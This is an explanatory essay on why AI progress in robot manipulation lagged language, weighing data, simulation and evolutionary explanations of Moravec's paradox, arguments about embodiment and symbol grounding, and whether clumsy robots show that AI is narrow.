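Dyna Robotics (2026) took this furthest by training DYNA-2, a model it announced in August, on more than a million hours of first-person human video. The table converts the main figures into years of continuous recording.

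| Data | Years |
|---|---|
| Text and images behind a large vision-language model (time to read or view them) | About 100,000 |
| Videos on YouTube, according to Goldberg | About 35,000 |
| DYNA-2's human video | 114 |
| Generalist AI's manipulation data in 2026 | 57 |
| Ambi's package sorting | 22 |
| Zheng and colleagues' human video | 2.4 |
| π0's robot data (2024) | 1.1 |

DYNA-2 improved with more video, but each further gain took much more of it. According to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video, fine-tuned each on robot data, and tested them on 14 tasks. They scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, an average gain of 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. At that rate, a score of 86% would take a billion hours of video, or about 114,000 years, which is close to Goldberg's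 figure. Four data points give only a crude trend, and individual tasks can improve suddenly. Success at turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. Still, without better methods, reliable manual skill would take a very large amount of video.

### Practice that a program can grade

A model needs fewer recordings if it can practise and find out which attempts worked. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun notes that a computer can run a program or check a proof, while most other outputs need a person to judge them. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from who won. Narayanan suggests that AI is worse at legal reasoning than at these tasks because no program can instantly grade a legal argument.

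Folding a shirt presents the same problem. No simple rule defines a good fold, and people had to grade each attempt when Physical Intelligence trained its laundry robot. Practice is also slow. A computer that tests one program per second can test a million in under 12 days. A robot that takes three minutes per shirt would need almost six years for a million attempts, and somebody would have to crumple the shirt again after each attempt.

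A simulator can run attempts quickly and grade them automatically. Goldberg accepts that this works well for drones and walking robots, but calls simulation unreliable for manipulation, where a small error in simulated friction or bending can make a real robot drop a glass of water.

Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* how much physical skill a model can now learn in simulation. They started with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model much smaller than GPT-6 Astra. Qwen planned to move the right objects to the right places in the right order in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. About a third specified positions the arm could not reach.

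The model then practised 40 simple simulated tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects. The simulator gave partial credit for approaching, grasping and lifting an object. After training, 85% of the model's movement commands were correct, while its plans had hardly changed. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, up from 5 before training. Astra also succeeded in 29 with the same harness, but took almost three times as long and cost 17 times as much.

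The model had trained on no real robot data, so this is strong evidence that a robot doesn't need 100,000 years of it to do simple jobs. The model had already learned what to do from web data, and it only needed the simulator to learn how to move. However, depth cameras measured each object's position, and ordinary software moved the arms. The tasks mostly involved rigid objects, so the results don't resolve Goldberg's concern about friction and bending.

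Robots don't necessarily learn a task sooner because success is easy to check, either. Anyone can see whether a peg is in its hole, yet robots could fold towels while they still had trouble inserting pegs.

### The tasks that nobody mentions

Narayanan doubts that there is a general pattern to explain. A fair test of Moravec's paradox would compare how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has done this, and that researchers discuss only two of the four combinations (easy or hard for people, easy or hard for AI).

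| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices |

Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so that difficulty for people has no connection with difficulty for AI. Nobody discusses the 25 that are easy for both, because they are boring, or the 25 that are hard for both, because there is no progress to report. In the remaining 50, every task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. The paradox then looks like a law, even though the full set of tasks contains no pattern.

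A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes the same argument and concludes that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines have little or no correlation. One commenter doubts that a single scale of difficulty makes sense. People can keep track of 3 symbols easily and 30 only with great effort, a tiny range compared with what computers can handle. At any given time, most tasks of a given kind are therefore either trivial or impossible for a machine.

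Attention also affects how much money and computing power a problem receives. Moravec reports that most AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while computer companies lent their fastest machines to chess for the publicity. Deep Blue won with chips that gave it about 6,000 times the computing power of an ordinary robotics program in 1998. Computers might have taken longer to win at chess if grasping had been the more glamorous problem.

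The selection argument is convincing against the popular claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but weaker against Moravec's original sentence, which was about perception and mobility. Roboticists have worked on grasping for decades, so the slow progress there isn't an artifact of which examples people chose.

### What the order of successes supports

Chess fits the explanations based on evolution and checkable answers, since the game is recent and has a clear winner. It doesn't fit the data explanation well, because Deep Blue stored openings and endings but won mainly by examining 200 million positions per second.

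Language is a problem for Moravec's version of the evolutionary account. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power would slowly flood. He put chess in the foothills and social interaction on the high peaks, along with locomotion and hand-eye coordination. But chatbots became fluent well before robots became good with their hands. Erdil's version fits better, because he ranks chess as easier than language and language as easier than muscle control, but he wrote after the chatbots had arrived. The data explanation accounts for language most directly, because the web is full of text, and a program can check each word a model predicts against the next word in that text.

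Machines learned to recognise a cup before they could reliably pick one up because the web contains billions of photographs but hardly any recordings of grip force. Evolutionary age alone doesn't explain the gap, since sight and movement are both ancient. Computing power also mattered. Narayanan notes that most of the ideas behind the vision breakthrough of 2012 and 2013 dated from the 1980s and became practical only with graphics chips, which supports Moravec's belief that seeing takes a great deal of computation.

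Robots also became good at walking before they became good at handling objects. If older skills were harder for robots, the order would have been reversed, because animals walked long before any of them used tools. Ease of simulation and grading explains the order better, since a simulator models walking fairly accurately and a program can easily measure whether the robot fell.

The gains of autumn 2026 are the hardest test of these explanations. The evolutionary explanation gives no reason to expect rapid progress at that time. If OpenAI trained Astra on little robot data, which outsiders cannot confirm, its success also counts against a simple data gap. But Astra failed mostly at tasks requiring precise contact, where recordings are scarcest, which fits the data explanation. In January, Narayanan had warned that a breakthrough in robotics could come at any time and that the paradox offered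 false comfort. The warning looked wise by September, but it would have been equally consistent with no breakthrough.

Overall, data and practice explain the order of AI's successes better than evolution does. Evolution better explains why that order surprised people, because it accounts for how little effort we notice when we pick up a cup.

The explanations also lead to different predictions. If the main shortage is recordings, robots should improve at delicate work once developers collect large amounts of touch data. If grading and simulation matter more, robots should master rigid parts before cloth and food, which are harder to simulate. Erdil's account implies that plumbing and surgery will remain difficult for robots even after AI has automated most desk work.

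## Does general intelligence require a body?

AI systems could explain contract law and write software before they could reliably fold a pair of trousers. That order is awkward for an old idea in philosophy and cognitive science, that a mind needs a body. People who hold this idea can reply that language models don't really think. Judging the reply means separating three claims that often run together:

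- **The constitutive thesis:** bodily activity is part of what thinking is, so nothing can think without it.
- **The acquisition thesis:** a mind needs a body to develop thought, though it might go on thinking after losing the use of that body.
- **The assistance thesis:** a body makes learning faster or thinking better, but a mind can manage without one.

Suppose an accident leaves an adult unable to move or feel anything, but she can still do arithmetic in her head. Her case would count against the constitutive thesis but not against the acquisition thesis, because she learned arithmetic when she could still move and feel.

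Each claim can also cover all thinking or only some of it. It is easy to believe that fully understanding dancing requires a body, but much harder to believe this of arithmetic. The claim that general intelligence requires a body depends on the version that covers all thinking, including arithmetic.

### Skill, evolution, action and metaphor

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Many programs at the time applied written rules to stored facts, and Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't work that way. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver does it by feel and may not be able to state a rule. Dreyfus called this skilled coping and thought common sense depends on it. In his view, people with bodies and needs notice what matters in a room without searching a list of facts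 about rooms.

His argument mainly supports the acquisition thesis, since a machine with no bodily skills would have nothing to build common sense from. He comes close to the constitutive thesis when he treats coping as the basis of all understanding. His criticism of written rules has held up, but it doesn't easily apply to neural networks, which don't work from written rules.

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that perceive and move well, but very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a machine could move around and react. His laboratory at MIT built robots that relied on sensing the world instead of storing a detailed map of it. One of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. In "Intelligence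 Without Reason" (1991), Brooks made embodiment one of two cornerstones of this approach, along with situatedness, which means dealing directly with the surroundings.

This is a version of the acquisition thesis, and Brooks used it to recommend building skilled movement before reasoning. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed that order in *Intelligence without Robots*, arguing that researchers could study complete agents at much lower cost in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases. Developers of language models have since taken a route closer to Etzioni's, and reasoning came before skilled movement. Brooks was therefore wrong about the order in which engineers would have to build the two, though animals may have evolved them in that order.

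Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). In their enactive view, a creature's own actions help determine what it perceives. The constitutive thesis is that thinking consists of this continuing exchange, rather than of building an internal picture of a world that is already there.

One example used to argue that intelligence requires a body is an experiment on kittens raised in the dark. During their time in the light, some kittens walked about while pulling others in a small carriage, so both groups saw much the same things. The walkers later behaved normally, but the passengers bumped into objects and fell over edges. The experiment shows that kittens need to move to learn to use their eyes. It therefore supports the claim that a body is needed to acquire intelligence, though only for one skill, better than it supports the claim that thinking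 consists of action.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson conclude from the way people talk about abstract things that people build abstract concepts out of bodily ones. People say, for example, that prices rise and that a friend is warm. Lakoff and Johnson explain such phrases by early experience, since a pile gets higher as someone adds to it, and a child feels warmth when a parent holds them. This supports the acquisition thesis. It also supports the constitutive thesis if the bodily experience remains part of the meaning. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) read Lakoff and Johnson that way in *The Grounding Gap*.

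François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that a mind fits one kind of body. He thought a human baby's brain placed in an octopus would probably fail to control the body and soon die. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary that the brain is one piece of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. If intelligence belongs to that whole system, it involves the body by definition.

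Nobody has tried the octopus experiment, but GPT-6.2 Astra's test with a simulated humanoid comes close. After a little practice, the model was reliable at some tasks and hopeless at others. The fit between mind and body therefore matters, but a mind can partly adapt to a body it did not grow up in. MIRI also replied to Chollet that "almost supernatural" power over the environment is a good description of humans from a chimpanzee's point of view. Chimpanzees have hands and senses much like ours, so the body alone can't explain why humans have so much more power. Chollet could answer that culture explains it.

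### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

A separate group of arguments is about meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not just to the people reading the screen. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His example is a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters that the person can't read. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recalls that Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round. His argument runs as follows:

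1. Symbols can't all get their meaning from other symbols.
2. In a purely symbolic program, symbols connect only to other symbols.
3. Therefore the symbols in such a program have no meaning for the program itself.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. The senses produce a picture-like copy of an object, and the system reduces this copy to the features that mark out a category. A basic set of words gets its meaning from these categories, and other words get theirs from combinations of the basic ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from being told that it looks like a horse with stripes.

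A camera and a network that learns categories would be enough for Harnad's solution, which doesn't involve arms or legs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticized only symbolic AI, and that he hoped to solve the problem by combining symbols with neural networks. His argument therefore supports a need for sensory input, which requires much less than a body.

*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* rejects the symbol grounding problem as badly posed because the problem assumes the theory that thought consists of manipulating symbols. But the concern has lasted longer than the theory, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still describes text as ungrounded.

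### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the worry to language models. In their story, two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and learns to predict how each will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

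Small talk goes well. When the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it gets by with a compliment. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. In premises, the argument is:

1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which concerns things outside language.
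2. A system trained only on text receives the expressions but no independent evidence of the intentions.
3. Text alone therefore doesn't contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. So a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give sensible advice, but that doesn't directly refute them. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs or records of successful conversations, and most current chatbots have also trained on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers.

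The weak point is the step from the second premise to the third. People choose their words based on how things are, so patterns in a large body of text reflect patterns in the world. An octopus that had read thousands of accounts of ropes, knots and bears would know that ropes hold sticks together, even if it couldn't recognize a rope by sight. Bender and Koller answer that this is only a reflection of meaning, and that people keep forming new intentions that past responses don't cover. They therefore expected the octopus to eventually give wrong replies.

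They also wrote that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages could translate as well as one trained on matched translations. The alternative, they wrote, would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Since a similar reply could be made to any performance in text, no such performance could settle the matter.

### Chalmers's thinker without senses

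Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduces these arguments to the claim that language models lack genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He counts feelings of the body's position and condition as senses, so his answer also covers views that base thought on the body.

Chalmers targets the second line. He imagines a pure thinker, a being that has never been able to sense anything or form mental images, but that might judge that one plus one is two or prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that we should accept it as possible unless some theory of thought rules it out. He considers five theories, which make thought depend on sensory experience, the environment, external tools, the body or action. Each is plausible for some thoughts, but one would have to hold for all thoughts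 to rule out a pure thinker, and he finds no good case that any does.

A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, but it couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "walking", or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could also exchange text with people, it could think about much more. Someone who reads about Barack Obama can think about him without having seen him, because the name connects the reader, through other speakers, to the man. Chalmers sees no reason why a machine that thinks couldn't refer to things in the same way. This is a direct reply to the octopus argument, in which the lack of first-hand contact is decisive.

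It is easier to imagine a thinker that already has the concept "two" than to explain how it acquired that concept, and Chalmers partly concedes this gap in his argument. He thinks a human with no working senses from birth would very likely never develop thought. His reply therefore counts against the constitutive thesis but leaves the acquisition thesis open for people. He doesn't argue that language models think, only that their lack of senses doesn't prove that they don't.

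### People who lack a sense from birth

People who lack a sense provide a partial test. Helen Keller often comes up in this debate, but Chalmers notes that she could touch, taste and smell, and that she was not born deaf or blind. People blind from birth provide better evidence, and several studies have found that their concepts of colour resemble those of sighted people. Minervino, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, add that theories like Lakoff and Johnson's predict that blind people should lag in understanding visual metaphors. The few earlier studies of how blind people understand metaphors had found no difference between them and sighted people.

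The most relevant case is an American woman whom researchers call Kim. Mason, Reder and colleagues (2024) report in *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* that she has never felt touch, temperature or pain on her skin. With her eyes closed, she doesn't know where her hands and feet are. As a schoolgirl, she held a pan straight from the oven and found the blisters hours later.

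Kim was reading by age three, earned a law degree and passed the bar exam on her first attempt. She scored above average on intelligence tests. She can't stand or walk without support, and she feeds herself with the help of a mirror. The missing feedback has severely limited her movement but hasn't prevented her from thinking abstractly.

In *The unembodied metaphor* (2023), Phillips, Grenoble and Mason tested whether a woman born without a sense of touch understands expressions that come from touch, such as "driving a hard bargain". She, 24 of her friends and relatives, and 39 strangers each answered 80 multiple-choice questions. She did at least as well as the other groups, according to UChicago News' *Learning about sensation without experiencing it*.

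Brain scans had seemed to favour Lakoff and Johnson. *Metaphorically feeling* (2012) reports that sentences with texture metaphors activate a part of the brain that processes touch more than literal sentences with the same meaning do. But Kim's results suggest that people can understand such metaphors without memories of touch, even if most people draw on those memories. In *Are metaphors embodied?* (2021), Desai describes the research using brain scans and studies of brain injuries as controversial.

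Kim's knowledge of touch has gaps. She assumed that grits, the food, were gritty until her mother corrected her. She explained that her definitions of such words come only from what other people have told her. Taste words such as "sweet" mean nothing to her, although she has heard them all her life.

Kim is a single case, and she has a body with normal sight, hearing and balance. She has also moved around and dealt with people since infancy. Her case shows that a person can become a capable thinker without touch, but not that someone could do so without any senses at all.

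### What models learn about smelling, touching and moving

Language models allow a more extreme test because they learn the word "flower" without ever smelling or holding one. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports the largest such test. The researchers had four models from 2023 rate about 4,400 words, then compared the ratings with those of thousands of people. The ratings covered general features, such as how exciting or pleasant a thing is, and how much people experience it through each of six senses or through actions of five parts of the body.

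For each feature, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows how many features there were on which the researchers found no sign that the model did worse.

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM 2 (text only) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
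| Sensory (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models learned the most from text about general features and the least about movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that either people seldom describe their movements in writing or concepts of movement depend more on having a body. The first explanation would mean a shortage of data like the one that holds back robots, and only the second would support the constitutive thesis.

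The models trained on images matched people's ratings more closely, especially for features connected with sight. How strongly a feature is connected with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between Google's two models. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can often see that something is soft or rough.

Images may not account for all of the improvement, because GPT-4 was also a more capable model in general. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues take as support for their conclusions. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result suggests that better training on text can produce much of the same improvement.

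The ratings also measure only how well a model predicts people's answers to a questionnaire, which is narrower than understanding. When the researchers asked the models how they experienced a word, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how human beings experience it instead. A model can therefore pass the test without having any sensory concept of its own, or fail because it predicts the answers poorly.

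*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that training can bring a model's representations of words closer to people's without giving it a new sense. Wu, Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on others. The correlation between how the model and people arranged words by similarity rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch words also improved its ratings of English ones, so it had done more than memorize answers. But training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped very little, which suggests that part of the gain was skill at this task.

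Newer models have a subtler weakness. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer emotions and inner states. No model's pattern of answers correlated above 0.37 with people's, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97 with each other. When the researchers asked for ratings on named features, such as emotion or touch, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people.

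Larger models gave better ratings but not more humanlike lists. The models therefore contain a good deal of information about how people experience abstract ideas, but their lists don't reflect it as people's lists do. This difference doesn't show that the models reason worse than people about art or justice.

### Which thesis survives

The constitutive thesis is weakest as a claim about all thinking. Systems without bodies write programs and plan chores, and Kim practises abstract thought without the bodily feelings that were supposed to support it. If a defender replies that what language models do isn't thinking, the thesis no longer helps predict which problems a machine without a body can solve, which is what matters to most people who ask about general intelligence. A narrower version remains plausible for concepts such as "sweet" or "dancing", which may be incomplete without the experience.

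The thesis that a machine needs a body to acquire general intelligence depends on what counts as a body. Harnad asked for some sensory input, and Bender and Koller asked for data that connect words with the world. A camera or a collection of labelled photographs could meet either demand. Children seem to need more. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard them from a person in the room, but not when they heard them on television. But the babies needed another person's attention, which a learner can receive without limbs. None of these arguments shows that a machine must have arms and legs before it can learn to reason.

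Language models depend on bodies indirectly. The people who wrote their training text had dropped wet glasses and burned their fingers, and the models learned from the descriptions. The experiments therefore show that a machine can learn to reason without a body of its own, but not that thought could have arisen in a world where nothing had a body.

The assistance thesis, that a body helps intelligence develop, holds up best, mainly as a claim about efficiency and physical skill. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. Bodily experience may explain part of the difference, although the brain's inherited structure could also explain much of it.

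Learning to see or act seems to help AI little with abstract work so far. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without images got similar scores on law exams and other standard tests. SIMA 2 lost some ability in mathematics and science when it learned to act in games. Training in movement helps mostly with movement. After Pikus and colleagues trained a language model in a simulator, it moved robot arms far better but planned no better.

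## Does weak physical skill show that AI is narrow?

A machine that learned to reason without a body might still be narrow, and some sceptics take clumsy robots as proof that it is. Their argument seems to run as follows:

1. A system with general intelligence can do roughly what people can do.
2. Today's AI systems can't do many physical tasks that almost any adult can do.
3. Today's AI systems therefore lack general intelligence.
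4. A system that lacks general intelligence is narrow.

Step 2 was still true in November 2026, when no language model in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test got any laundry into the washing machine. Step 4 is doubtful because it allows no level of generality between a chess program and a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers define and test agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to sorting AI into "narrow" and "general" and proposed five levels of generality. Only an agent that could do every human cognitive task would reach the top level.

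Most of the disagreement is about step 1, because "narrow" can mean at least three things.

| Reading | A system is narrow if | Evidence that it isn't narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It can't do much of what people do | Success at most ordinary human tasks |
| Transfer | Learning in one field doesn't help it in others | Fast progress in a field it never trained on |
| Mechanism | Engineers must add a special part for each field | The same system takes on new fields unchanged |

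A system can be narrow in one sense and not in another. A newborn baby has poor coverage because it can do almost nothing, but it will learn to do many things. A company could get wide coverage with no transfer by putting a thousand specialist programs behind one chat window.

### Whether hands count

On the coverage reading, the answer depends on which human abilities go on the list. Early lists included physical ones. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight.

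The best-known physical test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes how Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2012. The robot has to find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in a cabinet. In a version published by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, the robot starts outside the front door and must also explain itself to the householder.

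Supporters of such tests want to measure what people do. The Foresight Institute links the coffee test to a 2005 proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who thought a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the jobs people are paid for. Robotics researchers make a related point in Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), which compares language models to sophisticated calculators for words and argues that fluent language without a body is not a sufficient test of intelligence.

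Other researchers do not require physical skill for AGI. In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind required cognitive abilities and metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. According to *Defining AI Agents*, they accepted that physical ability makes a system more general but did not require it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, also deals only with cognition.

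*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a system from 0% to 100% across ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision. It leaves out motor skill and touch to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to drop six physical or sensory abilities from the theory of human abilities they started with. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version of that theory, including touch, awareness of one's own movement, and motor skill. If all 16 had equal weight, a system that was perfect at ten and incapable of the six they dropped would score 62.5% instead of 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues do include moving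 a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, in their speed tests, so the boundary between physical and cognitive skill isn't sharp.

OpenAI defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In September 2026, the company said that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the start of AGI, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). The table applies four definitions to an imaginary system that matches people at all desk work but can't handle objects.

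| Definition or test | Is the system generally intelligent? |
|---|---|
| Coffee test | No |
| OpenAI's definition | It depends on how much valuable work is manual, and on beating people rather than matching them |
| "Levels of AGI" | It can be, but it would be more general with hands |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Yes, with a score of 100% |

If physical skill counts towards breadth, AI was still much narrower than people in November 2026. Robots that reliably did ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes would be evidence against this. If it doesn't count, AI's clumsiness is irrelevant, but AI may fall short for other reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories, and judged the AI of the time narrower than well-educated people.

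Excluding physical skill doesn't excuse every failure by a robot, though. If a chatbot is watching through a phone's camera and telling someone how to make coffee, but can't find the filters, the failure isn't physical. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 test, about a quarter of attempts still failed when a person replaced the VLA. Any of those failures that came from seeing or planning badly count as cognitive on almost any definition.

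### The argument from paralysis

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are generally intelligent. To the objection that the models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being almost completely paralysed and interacting with the world mostly through text and synthesized speech. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

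People who become paralysed keep their general intelligence, so general intelligence does not require physical skill.

In a reply to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. Conner thinks the serious reason for requiring a body is that a general intelligence must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking did. In another reply, Daniel Story found Chen and colleagues inconsistent. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, some of which involve movement, but then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans, even though their own definition is based on humans.

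Being unable to move is also different from moving badly. Paralysis cuts the connection between the brain and the muscles, but a paralyzed person may still know exactly how to pour a cup of tea. When RoboCurve gave GPT-6 Astra working robot arms in September 2026, the model lacked the skill to use them well and fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts.

Kim, the woman born without a sense of touch, is a better example for Chen and colleagues' argument. She never acquired ordinary physical skill, but nobody would call her mind narrow. Her case supports the claim that a general mind doesn't need physical skill, though it can't show that any particular machine has such a mind.

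Chen and colleagues judge whether AI is general by its performance. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models had already reached the first two. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that performance alone proves little, because a large enough table of stored answers could give the same replies without any intelligence. But nobody could store an answer for every situation a robot might meet, so a robot's success in unfamiliar places is harder to attribute to stored answers.

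### LeCun and Hassabis on whether anyone is general

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun denied this on a podcast in December 2025 and that Demis Hassabis answered him publicly.

LeCun's main example was chess. He argued that people are bad at it by a computer's standards because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play. He also used Moravec's paradox, noting that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can. In remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), he said that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them.

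If LeCun is right, people and AI are both narrow, and weak physical skill would show only that they have different specialities. That would undermine the sceptics' argument, which depends on people being general in some way that AI is not.

Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect". He found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accepted that any real system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

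The comparison with Turing machines sets too low a bar. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory and the right program would meet it, and the bar doesn't distinguish a robot that learns to fold trousers in an hour from one that needs a thousand years. Hassabis's point about hunter-gatherers is more useful because it concerns how far a mind can go beyond what shaped it. In January 2026, more than seven months before Astra's release, he said that AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

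### How far skill transfers

Hassabis's point leads to the transfer reading, on which a mind is general if it can use what it learned in one field to get better at another. Knowledge transfers well when a robot has to decide what to do. In 2023, RT-2 could follow instructions that it needed knowledge from the web to understand. Game-playing networks learned new games faster after training on others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover.

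*VICTR* found the same strength in a pilot test on a real robot. The researchers gave Astra either ten demonstrations of a task or none. Astra always identified the right objects and what each was for, and it made purposeful progress even without a demonstration.

Transfer is much weaker once a robot touches an object. Web knowledge gave RT-2 no new movements, and in September 2026 Astra succeeded in only 4% of its attempts at simulated precision tasks. Transfer from movement to abstract thought has also been slight.

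People also need practice to learn new physical skills. Someone who has read many books about tennis will still serve badly on the first day, and a skilled surgeon can't play the piano without lessons. An AI's poor first attempt at a physical task is therefore weak evidence that it is narrow. The evidence would be much stronger if the AI needed far more practice than a person to learn the task.

By that standard, language models did fairly well in November. After only five practice attempts at each task, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded more than half the time with an unfamiliar humanoid body. A person might also need a few tries to control such a robot, but probably wouldn't need them to put a shirt into a washing machine by hand. However, The Decoder reported in 2026 that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, thinks today's models still can't learn from experience.

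Another test is whether a model that improves in one field also improves in others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor in intelligence. The evidence for AI is mixed. Astra was better than its predecessors at both 3D design and robot control, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was far better than Gemini 4 Argon at coding and only slightly better with robots. More results like Carbon's would be evidence that gains in one field don't carry over broadly to others.

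### Whether robots need a special part

If generality is judged by mechanism, a general system shouldn't need a new component for every field. Robot control has moved towards this standard, from SayCan's separate policy for each skill, to a single vision-language-action (VLA) model trained on robot data, to language models that choose movements without a trained low-level policy.

NVIDIA measured how well this works in a study published in October. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra and run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding software, completed 74.8% of the tasks on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, while the best specialised model completed 51.0%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). When Astra produced its actions directly, without Codex, it completed 66.3%, still more than the specialised model, according to 宋's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026).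 Because the tasks were simulated, these results don't show that Astra is better with physical robots.

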